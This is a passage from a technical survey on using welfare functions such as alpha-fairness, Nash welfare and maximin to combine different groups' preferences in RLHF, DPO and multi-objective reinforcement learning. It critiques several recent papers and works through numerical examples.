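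The third step, called pessimism, stops the optimizer from choosing a policy merely because there is little data about it. Since welfare rises with every group's utility, the worst case gives each group the lowest utility in its own confidence set.

With K groups and n comparisons from each, Zhong and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

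C · √[(s² + d s² log d / K + log(K/δ)) / n],

with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor C is large when the comparisons cover the best policy's responses poorly. The formula is the same for the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian (maximin) objectives. They conclude that the choice among these rules mainly determines the social goal, not the difficulty of learning the rewards.

That conclusion holds for the rate at which the error shrinks with n, but the size of the error can still differ because C depends on the best policy, which can vary with the welfare function. If annotators rarely saw the kind of response that helps the worst-off group, C can be much larger for maximin than for the average.

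The Nash product introduces another constant, C₀, which Zhong and colleagues add to every reward to keep all utilities positive. They acknowledge that the choice of C₀ can change which policy is best. If raw scores lie between −1 and 1 and C₀ is 1.1, utilities lie between 0.1 and 2.1, and the Nash product's geometric mean can magnify small estimation errors by a factor of up to about 2.8. If C₀ is 10, it barely magnifies them, but utilities then lie between 9 and 11 and the Nash product ranks policies almost as the average does. The average and the minimum never magnify errors in this way.

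When groups supply unequal amounts of data, the guarantee uses the smallest group's n for every welfare function, which hides an advantage of the average. Suppose nine groups supply 10,000 comparisons each and a tenth supplies 100. If each group's error is proportional to 1/√n, the tenth group's error is ten times the others'. The average of the ten errors is about a fifth of the largest, while maximin may have to rely entirely on the group with the largest error.

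Sharing directions gives a better guarantee than training separate reward models only if the number of groups, K, is much larger than s², where s is the number of shared directions. With ten groups, even three shared directions are too many for the guarantee to improve. The analysis also assumes that developers know each annotator's group and that annotators answer honestly.

A simulation by Zhong and colleagues suggests that joint learning can still help in practice. It has 24 groups in three clusters with different preferences, and half the groups in each cluster supply twice as many comparisons as the rest. Joint learning came closer to the best Nash welfare than separate learning did at every sample size. Pooling left a large gap however much data it used, even when every group had equal total weight. Reweighting the groups cannot restore information that pooling discards. But the simulated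 data fit the assumed model, so the test does not show what happens when real preferences depart from it.

### Combining rewards or opinions

Park and colleagues choose the exponential family because it is shift invariant. Their guarantee resembles that of Zhong and colleagues but includes a factor that depends on κ. They do not work out how fast this factor grows.

The proof of this guarantee has a gap. It defines the factor as the largest possible ratio of the error in the difference between two exponentials to the error in the difference between two rewards. Park and colleagues treat this ratio as finite, but it has no upper limit. Suppose the true rewards of two responses are 1 and 0 and the estimates are 0 and −1. The estimated difference between the rewards is exactly right, but the difference between their exponentials is wrong. Comparisons identify differences in reward, but an exponential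 rule also depends on the reward levels. If something else determines the levels, errors of at most ε in the rewards change W_κ by at most ε at any κ.

Park and colleagues also consider richer feedback. Instead of picking one answer, each annotator states a probability for every answer, which they call a probabilistic opinion. The developer combines the opinions with a power mean for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. With Pᵢ(a) for annotator i's probability of answer a, the pooled probability is proportional to

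(Σᵢ Pᵢ(a)^(−κ))^(−1/κ),

or to the geometric mean when κ = 0.

They link this formula to reward aggregation under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers. In that model, Pᵢ(a) = exp(Rᵢ(a))/Zᵢ, where Rᵢ(a) is annotator i's reward for answer a and Zᵢ is the sum of exp(Rᵢ) over all answers. If every annotator has the same Zᵢ, the power mean of the opinions is proportional to exp(W_κ(R(a))). Pooling the opinions then gives the same probabilities as combining the rewards with W_κ and applying Plackett–Luce to the result.

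The theorem assumes only that all annotators share a lower bound on their rewards, which is not enough to make combining rewards equivalent to pooling opinions. Suppose one annotator assigns two answers rewards of 0 and 0, and another assigns them 0 and 2. With κ = 1, combining the rewards gives the second answer a probability of 64%, while pooling the opinions gives it 77%. The two methods always agree at κ = 0, where the Zᵢ cancel. At other values, opinion pooling amounts to choosing each annotator's zero point so that every Zᵢ is equal. This is another way of fixing the scale, and it need not reflect how well off anyone is.

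Under this link, averaging people's probabilities corresponds to κ = −1, which is negative inequality aversion. If the Zᵢ are equal, a developer who averages this way favors the people who already like an answer most.

Developers can use pooled opinions in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference policy. In the variant by Park and colleagues, the developer pools the annotators' opinions on two answers, draws the "preferred" answer at random according to the pooled probabilities, and takes an ordinary DPO step. Inequality aversion changes only the labels, so existing DPO code needs little modification.

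High aversion makes these labels easier to manipulate. In an example by Park and colleagues, one annotator gives the first of two answers a probability of 60%, and everyone else gives it 20%. Maximin pooling produces 33%. If the dissenter exaggerates and reports 87%, the result rises to the 60% they wanted, no matter how many other annotators there are. With ten annotators and κ = 0, the same exaggeration moves the result only from 23% to 26%. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the effect of their reports on others, which makes honesty the best strategy, but few annotation projects could easily introduce such charges.

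We can learn little from their experiments about how to choose κ. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and combined rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence at five values of κ. These rewards represent qualities of a summary, not groups of people, and they reported sample summaries but no welfare scores. They also left out pessimism because of the computation it requires.

### When the worst-off group has the least data

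Welfare functions act on estimated utilities, and the lowest estimate often belongs to the group with the noisiest data. Suppose ten groups are equally well off, and a developer estimates nine of their utilities with a standard error of 0.02 and the tenth with a standard error of 0.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the tenth group has the lowest estimate about 44% of the time, compared with 10% if all the standard errors were equal. Maximin then puts all the weight on that group. The tenth group also has the highest estimate about 44% of the time, in which case maximin gives it no weight.

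The exponential family gives a simple formula for the average effect. If an estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the expected value of its exponential term is

exp(−κ(u − κs²/2)).

On average, the group counts as if its utility were lower by κs²/2. With s = 0.2, the reduction is 0.1 at κ = 5 and 0.4 at κ = 20. A developer who raises κ to protect badly served groups therefore also gives more weight to badly measured ones.

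Pessimism strengthens this tendency. Suppose three groups all have an estimated utility of 0.6, but the margins of error are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3. The pessimistic utilities are then 0.55, 0.55 and 0.3. With α = 5, the third group gets 91% of the weight even though its estimated utility is the same as the others'. Extra attention to a poorly understood group may be reasonable, but it means that most of the training signal comes from the least reliable reward model.

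*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) tested what this means for MaxMin-RLHF, the maximin method of Chakraborty and colleagues. They replicated one of its small experiments, in which a language model writes film reviews for a majority that likes positive reviews and a minority that likes concise ones. The minority's score fell as its share of the data shrank, and the method came close to treating the two groups equally only when that share reached about 20%.

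Their remedy, which resembles the shared directions of Zhong and colleagues, is a reward model with one layer that learns from everyone's comparisons, followed by a separate output for each group. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews and grade-school math problems, changing the groups' preferences from those in the replication. In the math task, the majority mainly wants short answers and the minority mainly wants answers that proceed through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score.

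| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared layer | Math, MaxMin-RLHF | Math, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A maximin policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on math, so estimation error substantially lowered both methods' scores. The shared layer helped on reviews at every minority share. On math it helped a great deal at shares up to 10% but hurt at 15% and 20%. It also lowered the math win rate, the fraction of prompts on which a method beats the policy trained on true rewards, at those two shares. The win rate was 25% with the shared layer and 31% without it at a 15% share, and 23% and 32% at 20%, although Mukherjee and colleagues describe their method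 as dominating on this measure. A likely explanation is that sharing reduces noise but makes the groups' rewards more alike, which hurts once the minority has enough data of its own. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters in the policy.

Mukherjee and colleagues' theory for the remedy is too optimistic. They state that each group's estimation error shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whatever the group's own share. This cannot be true of a group with no comparisons, because how much that group cares about each shared trait cannot be inferred from other people's data. The bound by Zhong and colleagues is more plausible here, since its s²/n term shrinks only when the group supplies more data.

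Mukherjee and colleagues also argue that maximin needs extra data to identify the worst-off group. In their analysis, the extra amount grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next worst-off. This is compatible with the finding by Zhong and colleagues that the rate is the same for every welfare function, because their rate describes error in the final welfare score. When two groups are almost equally badly off, telling them apart takes a lot of data, but confusing them lowers welfare very little, so a developer who cares about the final score doesn't need to know which group is worst off.

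### Deciding whose comparisons to collect

Collecting more comparisons from a poorly measured group reduces the noise itself. But human labels are expensive, and developers increasingly use language models to predict what a given person would prefer. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare function to decide which predictions to replace with real labels.

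Their "utility" measures the quality of the training labels for one person. It is 1 minus the average squared error of the predicted preferences, and a comparison with a real label counts as having no error. If Uᵢ is person i's utility, the method chooses a fixed number of comparisons to label so as to maximize

Σᵢ wᵢ(Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ,

with a logarithm in place of the power at ρ = 0. This is weighted alpha-fairness with α = 1 − ρ. The weights wᵢ let the developer favor a target group, whose members each count γ times as much as other people. The constant ε is 0.5 in the main experiments.

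The value of labeling one comparison is approximately the expected reduction in error, times wᵢ, times (Uᵢ + ε)^(−α). The true error is unknown before the label is collected, so Ding and colleagues estimate it from the predictions of three other language models. Their method repeatedly labels the comparison with the highest estimated value and updates the utility Uᵢ of the person the label is for. They prove that this procedure finds the best selection for the estimated objective, because a label for one person does not affect anyone else's utility and each person's most valuable labels come first. The proof does not guarantee that the estimates are accurate.

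Ding and colleagues compare two settings. The first has γ = 1 and ρ = 1, which maximizes average label quality. The second has γ = 2, so members of the target group count double, and ρ = −5, which corresponds to α = 6.

An α of 6 has a moderate effect here. A prediction of 50% always has a squared error of 0.25, so a person whose preferences the model can only guess at has a utility of 0.75, while a person with perfect labels has a utility of 1. Adding 0.5 to both utilities gives the first person (1.5/1.25)⁶ ≈ 3 times the weight of the second. The same α applied to rewards of 0.2 and 0.9 would give a ratio of more than 8,000, so we can't infer the right α for combining rewards from one that works for data collection.

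Fixed group weights and aversion to inequality can also conflict. Ding and colleagues prove that if one selection gives the worst-represented person the highest possible utility, strong enough aversion (a sufficiently negative ρ) leads to that selection whatever the fixed weights are, so the target group's extra weight no longer matters. At ρ = 1, by contrast, suitable weights can meet any set of minimum requirements for average label quality in separate groups that the budget allows.

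The experiments covered six collections of role-played user profiles and opinion-survey data from four regions. With real labels for 20% of the comparisons, the method improved label quality on average, among the 10% of people with the lowest utility, and in the target group. Changing γ and ρ shifted the gains among these three measures.

Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on four of the role-play collections. The second setting closed 75–86% of the gap in average predictive quality between training only on predicted labels and training only on true ones. Because this setting changes both γ and ρ, it is unclear how much of the gain came from inequality aversion. Adding a correction for bias in the predicted labels left the average similar but improved results for the worst-predicted people.

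The role-play preferences are synthetic, and the experiments used existing labels instead of asking new people. Real annotators may be less consistent, which would make each label less informative. The trained policies are scored on how well they predict each person's choices, so a high score among the worst-represented people does not show that a single model serving everyone would satisfy them.

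## How the parameter changes policy optimization

Once a developer has a reward model for each group and a welfare function, they can train the policy. They can combine the groups' rewards for each response, as Park and colleagues do, or first average each group's rewards over the policy's responses and then combine the averages, as Zhong and colleagues do.

Applying the welfare function to expected rewards or to each response separately makes no difference at α = 0, but the choice can reverse the ranking of policies at higher values. Suppose two groups give one response rewards of 1 and 0, a second response 0 and 1, and a compromise 0.4 and 0.4. One policy flips a coin between the first two responses, and another always gives the compromise. The coin flip gives each group an expected reward of 0.5, so it ranks higher when maximin is applied to expected rewards. But each of its responses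 leaves one group with 0, so the compromise ranks higher when maximin is applied to each response separately.

This disagreement does not require extreme inequality aversion. Taking a power mean for each response favors the compromise at every α above 0.24, whereas taking a power mean of expected rewards favors the coin flip at every α.

Fan and colleagues explain the gap with Jensen's inequality, by which the average of W is never higher than W of the average if W is concave. They score each outcome because otherwise a policy that is unfair every time could count as fair. This reason is convincing for a political question that each user asks once, but less so for people who use a model every day, since an answer that suits them badly today may be balanced by a better one tomorrow.

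MaxMin-RLHF, another method for language models, combines expected rewards. Xiong and Singh define a combined reward for each response, but their algorithm uses expected rewards.

Scoring each response separately also breaks the equivalence between alpha-fairness and the power mean. The two still rank individual responses in the same order, but they can rank policies differently because a policy's score is now an average over responses. Suppose one policy gives both groups 0.9 half the time and 0.1 half the time, while another always gives both groups 0.45. At α = 1, the average power mean is higher for the first policy (0.5 versus 0.45), but the average sum of logarithms is higher for the second (−1.60 versus −2.41). This is because the logarithms penalize variation from one response to the next, even when both groups are treated equally.

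### Combining the rewards for each response

Combining the rewards for each response gives a single reward function, so ordinary RLHF applies. For the exponential family, the best policy then has a simple formula. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward R is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β). If R(y) is W_κ applied to the groups' rewards for response y, then

exp(R(y)/β) = [(1/K) Σᵢ exp(−κrᵢ(y))]^(−1/(κβ)).

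Let zᵢ(y) = exp(rᵢ(y)/β), so that exp(−κrᵢ(y)) = zᵢ(y)^(−κβ). The expression in brackets is then an average of powers of the zᵢ, and the outer exponent undoes the power. The result is a power mean:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · M_q(z₁(y), …, z_K(y)), where q = −κβ.

A model trained for group i alone would have the policy πᵢ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · zᵢ(y), so zᵢ(y) measures how strongly that group's training would favor response y. At κ = 0, the power mean becomes the geometric mean. As κ grows, the power mean approaches the smallest zᵢ, and a response becomes likely only if every group's reward for it is high.

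When κ = 0, a developer can build the combined policy without the groups' rewards, by multiplying the groups' policies, each raised to the power 1/K, and rescaling the result. At any other κ, the developer also needs the constant that turns each π_ref · zᵢ into probabilities. This constant depends on the zero point of the group's rewards, which comparisons don't determine.

The table shows the results of both orders of aggregation for the three responses in the coin-flip example, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response equal probability.

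| κ | Compromise's probability, combining rewards for each response | Compromise's probability, combining expected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 62% | 16% |
| 5 | 87% | 16% |
| ∞ | 96% | 16% |

The last column does not change because the two groups' expected rewards are already equal, so inequality aversion has nothing to correct.

### Weights that change during training

Let Jᵢ be group i's expected reward under the current policy. The alpha-fair total is Σᵢ Jᵢ^(1−α)/(1 − α), and by the chain rule its gradient is

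Σᵢ Jᵢ^(−α) ∇Jᵢ.

Each ∇Jᵢ is the ordinary policy gradient for one group's reward, the direction that raises that reward fastest. Inequality aversion affects only how much each of these gradients counts. The training loop has four steps:

1. Sample prompts, generate responses with the current policy and score them with every group's reward model. Each group's average score is an estimate of Jᵢ.
2. Compute a weight for each group from these estimates.
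3. Add up the groups' rewards for each response using the weights, and take one ordinary reinforcement learning step on the combined reward, with the KL penalty.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

Suppose the current policy is A from the running example, with utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and α = 2. Group 3 then gets 91% of the weight. A typical response from A earns a combined reward of 0.26, while a response worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 to the three groups earns 0.59, so training makes responses like the second more likely. By the time the policy's utilities reach those of B, group 3's weight has fallen to 55% and the two responses earn 0.52 and 0.56, so training favors the second much less strongly.

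A developer should use the power mean's weights, (M_p/Jᵢ)^α / K, instead of Jᵢ^(−α). Both give the same ratios between groups, but their sizes differ, which changes how much a KL penalty affects the optimization. At policy A with α = 5, group 3's weight is 1.3 with the power mean and 3,125 with Jᵢ^(−α), which is large enough to make the penalty irrelevant.

The loop is necessary because the right reward for a response depends on how well the groups are doing on all the other responses. For example, a response worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2 should get a high reward if group 1 is behind and a low one if group 1 is ahead. A formula that uses only that response's values would give it the same reward in both cases.

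At the end of training, however, the weights stop changing. The welfare of expected rewards minus the KL penalty is a concave function of the policy's probabilities, and setting its derivative to zero gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β),

where wᵢ is group i's implied weight at the best policy. Training on a fixed weighted sum of rewards would produce the same policy if the developer knew these weights in advance. When a developer combines expected rewards, the whole effect of α is therefore to select one set of group weights, which then applies to every prompt.

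### Noisy estimates and large values of α

Errors in estimating Jᵢ from a limited number of responses make the weights Jᵢ^(−α) too large on average, because an estimate that is 10% too low raises the weight by more than an estimate that is 10% too high reduces it. If the standard error is 10% of Jᵢ, the average weight is about 3% too large at α = 2 and 17% too large at α = 5. The bias is largest for groups with noisy scores or low utilities. Larger batches reduce it, as does averaging the estimates over recent steps, though that average lags behind the current policy. The constant that Xu and colleagues add to each agent's expected reward also limits how far one low estimate can raise a weight.

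Large values of α also make the weights sensitive to errors in the utility estimates. Suppose two groups both have a true utility of 0.5, but one estimate is 5% too high and the other 5% too low. The group with the lower estimate gets 1.2 times the other's weight at α = 2 and about 150 times at α = 50. The next batch may swap the errors, and training would then push the policy in the opposite direction.

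Even with perfect estimates, training at a high α can swing back and forth between groups, because a 1% rise in a group's utility lowers its weight by about α%. If one step raises the worst-off group's utility by 2% and leaves the others unchanged, its weight relative to theirs falls by 4% at α = 2 and by 63% at α = 50. To avoid these swings, the developer has to reduce the size of each step roughly in proportion to 1/α.

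Near the maximin end, it is better to store the weights and change them gradually. The developer alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy on the weighted reward Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ. The second moves weight towards groups that are doing badly:

qᵢ ← qᵢ · exp(−ηJᵢ), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1,

where η is a small step size. At policy A with η = 0.1, group 3's weight relative to each other group's grows by only 7% per update, so one bad estimate does little harm. If the first update always found the best policy for the current weights, and η were small enough, the average of all these policies would come close to the maximin solution.

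With a small change, the method also works for the exponential family, whose implied weights are those chosen by an adversary who is penalised for moving away from equal weights. Before each update, the developer raises every qᵢ to the power 1 − η/κ, which pulls the weights back towards equality. The weights settle at the exponential family's implied weights, where qᵢ is proportional to exp(−κJᵢ).

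### Finding the weights by projection

A developer who wants to try several values of α would have to run the whole loop for each one. Xiong and Singh avoid most of this computation with a method that needs only policies trained on weighted sums of rewards. Their objectives are qualities such as harmlessness and humor, but an objective can also be one group's reward.

They start by defining a target set, which contains every list of utilities that the developer would consider good enough:

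(Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ^p)^(1/p) ≥ c, with every zᵢ ≥ 0.

Here aᵢ is the importance of objective i, p is the power-mean exponent, and c is the required level of welfare. The goal is to find a policy whose utilities are as close as possible to this set in Euclidean distance. Each utility is an expected reward minus the KL penalty.

Each round, the method finds the best policy for the current weights and averages that policy's utilities with those from earlier rounds. The direction from this average to the nearest point in the target set gives the next weights. Suppose the average is policy A's 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the target is at least 0.5 for every group. The nearest point is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, so the next round trains on group 3's reward alone.

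When p is finite, the direction is perpendicular to the boundary of the target set, and the weights are proportional to aᵢzᵢ^(−α), where z is the nearest point in the set. The weights in the alpha-fair gradient have the same formula, but this method computes them at z instead of at the current policy.

If the target c is the highest welfare that any policy can reach, the closest policy is also the one with the highest power mean. If c is higher than that, distance and welfare can rank policies differently. With p = −∞, which should give maximin, the running example produces C for c between 0.45 and 0.57, B for c between 0.57 and 1.59, and A above that. A higher target moves the result back towards the average because every group falls short and the method starts to trade one group's shortfall against another's.

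Xiong and Singh prove that the final policy's distance from the target exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most the sum of two terms. The first term shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of comparisons per objective, if the comparisons cover the relevant responses. The second shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The final policy picks one of the T policies at random for each use, so the guarantee applies to expected rewards.

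They also let each group have its own importance weights, exponent and required level. In a "consensus" version, the target is the region where all the groups' target sets overlap. Another version minimizes a power mean of the groups' squared distances from their target sets, and a higher exponent q gives more weight to groups far from their targets. In this second version, the second error term shrinks as T^(−1/(2q)). Halving it takes 4 times as many rounds at q = 1 and 16 times as many at q = 2, so greater aversion to unequal distances weakens the guarantee.

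Another version of the algorithm collects new comparisons in every round. Annotators also report which objective differs most between two responses, and the algorithm estimates the importance weights from these reports. The excess distance again shrinks as 1/√T for the consensus version. But the constant in the bound contains powers of exp(1/β), which is already about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The constant also depends on 1/p, which is infinite for the Nash product, where p = 0.

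### Reusing trained policies

The practical version of the method trains one policy per objective, only once. For any set of weights, it combines these policies by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Xiong and Singh take this step from earlier work by Shi and colleagues. Changing p or c then only requires searching for new weights, but every objective's model has to run whenever the system generates text.

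Xiong and Singh tested this on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using existing reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. They ran seven rounds and estimated the utilities from 100 samples in each. For p = 0.5, or α = 0.5, they compared the method with three alternatives. Two used the importance weights as fixed weights. One multiplied the trained policies' probabilities, as the projection method does, and the other averaged the trained models' parameters. The third trained on a power mean of the rewards for each response. The table gives the distance from the target set, so lower is better. It leaves out parameter averaging, which was farther from the target than projection in all ten settings.

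| Importance weights | Harmless and helpful: projection | Fixed weights | Reward for each response | Harmless and humorous: projection | Fixed weights | Reward for each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.555 | 0.335 | 0.337 | 1.767 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 1.459 | 0.578 | 0.572 | 2.011 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 1.314 | 0.720 | 0.723 | 1.970 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 1.004 | 0.630 | 0.722 | 2.411 |
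| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.526 | 0.217 | 0.396 | 2.068 |

Searching for weights clearly helps with the first pair of objectives but makes almost no difference in three of the five rows for the second pair. The poor results for the reward computed for each response are hard to interpret. That method had to replace negative rewards with zero, which removes the training signal for bad responses, and it maximized something other than the distance the test measured.

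At p = −∞, Xiong and Singh compared projection with MaxMin-RLHF, and each method did better on one pair of objectives. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two average rewards was 0.03 with projection and −0.14 with MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humor, it was 1.10 with projection and 1.15 with MaxMin-RLHF, which was also closer to the target, at a distance of 0.35 compared with 0.45. Xiong and Singh nevertheless describe their method as better in general.

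The last test used two imaginary groups, one with p = 0.5 and the other with p = −∞. Projection came closer to satisfying both groups than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in seven of ten settings. When the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, projection's distances were almost identical to those for the first group alone, so the second group's requirement hardly affected the result. Xiong and Singh tested no other values of p, so their results don't cover the range between α = 0.5 and maximin.

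### Reinforcement learning over many steps

A chatbot's answer can count as a single decision, but an agent may take many actions that affect the same people. Fan and colleagues describe an assistant that buys dessert for a household with conflicting tastes. The right choice this week depends on whose favorite it bought last week, so a fixed reward for each purchase is not enough.

In a more extreme example, the environment first gives 1 point to one of n users at random. The agent must then choose one user to leave out and give 1 point to everyone else. An agent that remembers who got the first point can leave that user out, so everyone ends up with 1 point and the Nash welfare (the geometric mean) is 1. An agent that ignores the past makes the right choice with probability 1/n and otherwise leaves someone with nothing, which makes the Nash welfare 0, so its expected Nash welfare is 1/n.

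Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total of each user's rewards and estimates each user's future reward under every action. It adds the two for each user and takes the action whose sums give the highest welfare.

The claimed proof that these estimates always converge has a step that fails when two actions have almost equal welfare. The proof requires a small change in the estimates to cause an even smaller change in the next ones. But suppose the estimates for two actions are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Raising one number by 0.01 can change which action the algorithm selects, and the values it learns from then jump by about 1.

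Finding the best policy is also computationally harder when the welfare function is applied to each outcome than when it is applied to expected rewards. Fan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best expected Nash welfare to within a certain constant factor is NP-hard, because dividing indivisible goods is a special case. Maximizing the Nash welfare of expected rewards avoids this difficulty, because a lottery can divide an indivisible good in expectation. The best policy can then be found efficiently when there are few enough states to list.

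Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi with several routes and on an agent that gathers gold, gems and swords. The algorithm achieved the highest Nash welfare in both tasks. The best fixed weights did worst in the taxi task, because no choice of weights made the taxi serve every route. Without a KL penalty, the best policy for fixed weights tends to concentrate on whatever those weights favor most. When the reward for swords was raised to 50 in the gathering task, the agent with fixed weights pursued swords and neglected gems, while the agent maximizing Nash welfare collected roughly the same mix as before.

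### Gini objectives

Siddique and colleagues (2020) apply generalized Gini welfare to users' expected rewards. They prove that this objective has an optimal policy that ignores the past, although that policy may have to choose its actions at random. Their policy-gradient method sorts users by estimated expected reward, assigns the rank weights in that order, and sums the users' gradients with those weights.

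Even when averaging comes first, a policy that is best from the starting state may no longer look best from a later state, because the calculation there leaves out the rewards already earned. The usual reinforcement learning shortcut of building the best plan from the best plans for later states therefore fails. Their adaptation of Q-learning instead maximizes the average of the welfare scores, which is a lower bound on the real objective by Jensen's inequality.

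Siddique and colleagues trained policies on Gini welfare in three tasks: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights for four roads, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers. Each user's weight was half that of the next worse-off user, so one user could lose up to 2 units for each unit the next worse-off user gained without lowering welfare. Compared with training on the average, training on Gini welfare raised the Gini score and reduced the variation between users in all three tasks. As expected, it also lowered average performance in the otter and traffic tasks.

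The halving rule gives the better-off half of the groups less weight as the number of groups grows. With two species, the better-off one still has a third of the weight. With 16 computers, the better-off eight together have only 0.4%, so their outcomes barely affect the objective. A designer who adds groups should choose the weights again.

One way to leave that choice open is to train for many sets of weights at once. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique and colleagues give the weights to a single network as an extra input and vary them during training, so a user can later request a policy for weights the network has not seen. On tasks with two, three and seven objectives, all three versions of this method that they tested reached higher Gini welfare than existing methods for learning many policies at once. The best version kept running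 totals of past rewards and used a stochastic policy.

They also measured hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies offers better and more varied trade-offs. In the task with three objectives, this version scored 24.4 and the best existing method 17.5. In the task with seven, the scores were 10.6 and 10.5, a difference well within the margin of error. These results suggest that training for fairness did not narrow the choice of policies, although hypervolume does not measure fairness itself.

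### Adjusting a policy without retraining it

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained policy unchanged and adjust its action probabilities during use. They include the running totals of each user's rewards, R, in the agent's state and define the reward for an action as the increase in welfare, W(R + r) − W(R), where r lists the rewards the action gives each user. Over an episode, these increases add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare. The problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again, but with many more states to learn about.

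A small network, trained on recorded behavior, estimates the total increase Q that will follow each action if the original policy then continues. The adjusted policy is

π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(Q(a)/β),

which has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the original policy as the reference. A developer can make the adjustment stronger or weaker at any time by changing β. Changing the welfare function requires a new estimate of Q, but not a new policy.

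Siddique and colleagues' method maximizes expected welfare, because the increases in welfare add up to the welfare of each episode. However, they say that they want to maximize the welfare of expected rewards, and they criticize Fan and colleagues for maximizing expected welfare.

The adjusted policies came from three standard algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN. In the otter task, they had the least variation between the species and the highest minimum population, better even than policies trained on Gini welfare from the start. The results were much weaker in another task, where the agent harvested four crops that grow back at different speeds.

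| Algorithm | Original policy: total reward | Worst-off crop | Adjusted policy: total reward | Worst-off crop | Trained on Gini welfare: total reward | Worst-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 804 | 0.03 | 483 | 52.12 |
| A2C | 600 | 0.01 | 695 | 0.02 | 614 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 | 639 | 0.22 | 619 | 0.05 |

The adjusted PPO policy still got 90% of its reward from one crop, although Siddique and colleagues call the adjusted policies fair as well as efficient. Only PPO trained on Gini welfare harvested a meaningful amount of every crop, and its total reward was the lowest in the table. The adjusted policy probably still favors one crop because reaching a neglected crop takes several steps. If the original policy would turn back after the first step, that step has little estimated value, so the adjustment does not encourage it.

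The original policies had been trained to maximize total reward, so adjusting them towards fairness should not have raised it by 15% or more unless they were far from optimal. The trade-off between fairness and total reward might be different with better-trained policies.

### Reranking sampled responses

The simplest way to adjust a language model's output after training is to generate several responses to a prompt, score each one with every group's reward model, and show the response whose scores give the highest welfare. Bakker and colleagues chose their consensus statements this way. Because α affects only the selection and not the policy, a developer can change it from prompt to prompt.

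Reranking also lets a developer compare values of α with little compute before starting a training run. The developer can use the stored scores to find the winning response at each value of α for thousands of prompts, without generating new responses, and then examine the prompts where the winner changes.

Reranking can only choose among responses that the model produces. If the compromise in the coin-flip example has a probability of one third, it appears at least once among four samples 80% of the time. If its probability is 1%, it appears among 16 samples only 15% of the time, and the other 85% of the time reranking cannot select it at any value of α. More generally, picking one of n samples cannot make any response more than n times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n. Training can move the policy much further. Reranking also multiplies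 the computation needed for every answer, since the system has to generate n responses and run K reward models on each.

Ordinary reranking scores each response separately, so a developer who cares about expected rewards needs to keep running totals here too. The system then chooses the response with the highest W(R + r). Once the totals are large compared with a single reward, this is almost the same as maximizing Σᵢ Rᵢ^(−α) rᵢ, which uses the same weights as the policy gradient. In the coin-flip example with α = 1, the system picks the compromise for the first two or three prompts and then alternates between the other two responses, so both groups average close to 0.5. With exact maximin, it picks the compromise every time, because a response that helps only one group cannot raise the minimum when the groups' totals are equal, and the system chooses for only one prompt at a time.

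## What experiments with language models found

With two groups and exact optimization, higher inequality aversion helps the worst-off group at some cost to the average, as many developers would expect. If one policy has both the higher average and the higher minimum, alpha-fairness prefers it at every α. Otherwise, one policy has the higher average and the other has the higher minimum, and raising α can only favor the second. This pattern can fail with three groups.

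| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.427 | 0.14 |
| Y | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.333 | 0.13 |

Alpha-fairness ranks Z first for α below about 0.75, Y from there to about 10.4, and Z again above that. Increasing α from 0 to 1 therefore lowers both the average and the minimum, and increasing it further to 20 raises both. Y ranks first in the middle of the range because it raises group 2 from 0.14 to 0.40. This gain doesn't affect the minimum, and group 3's loss outweighs it in the average.

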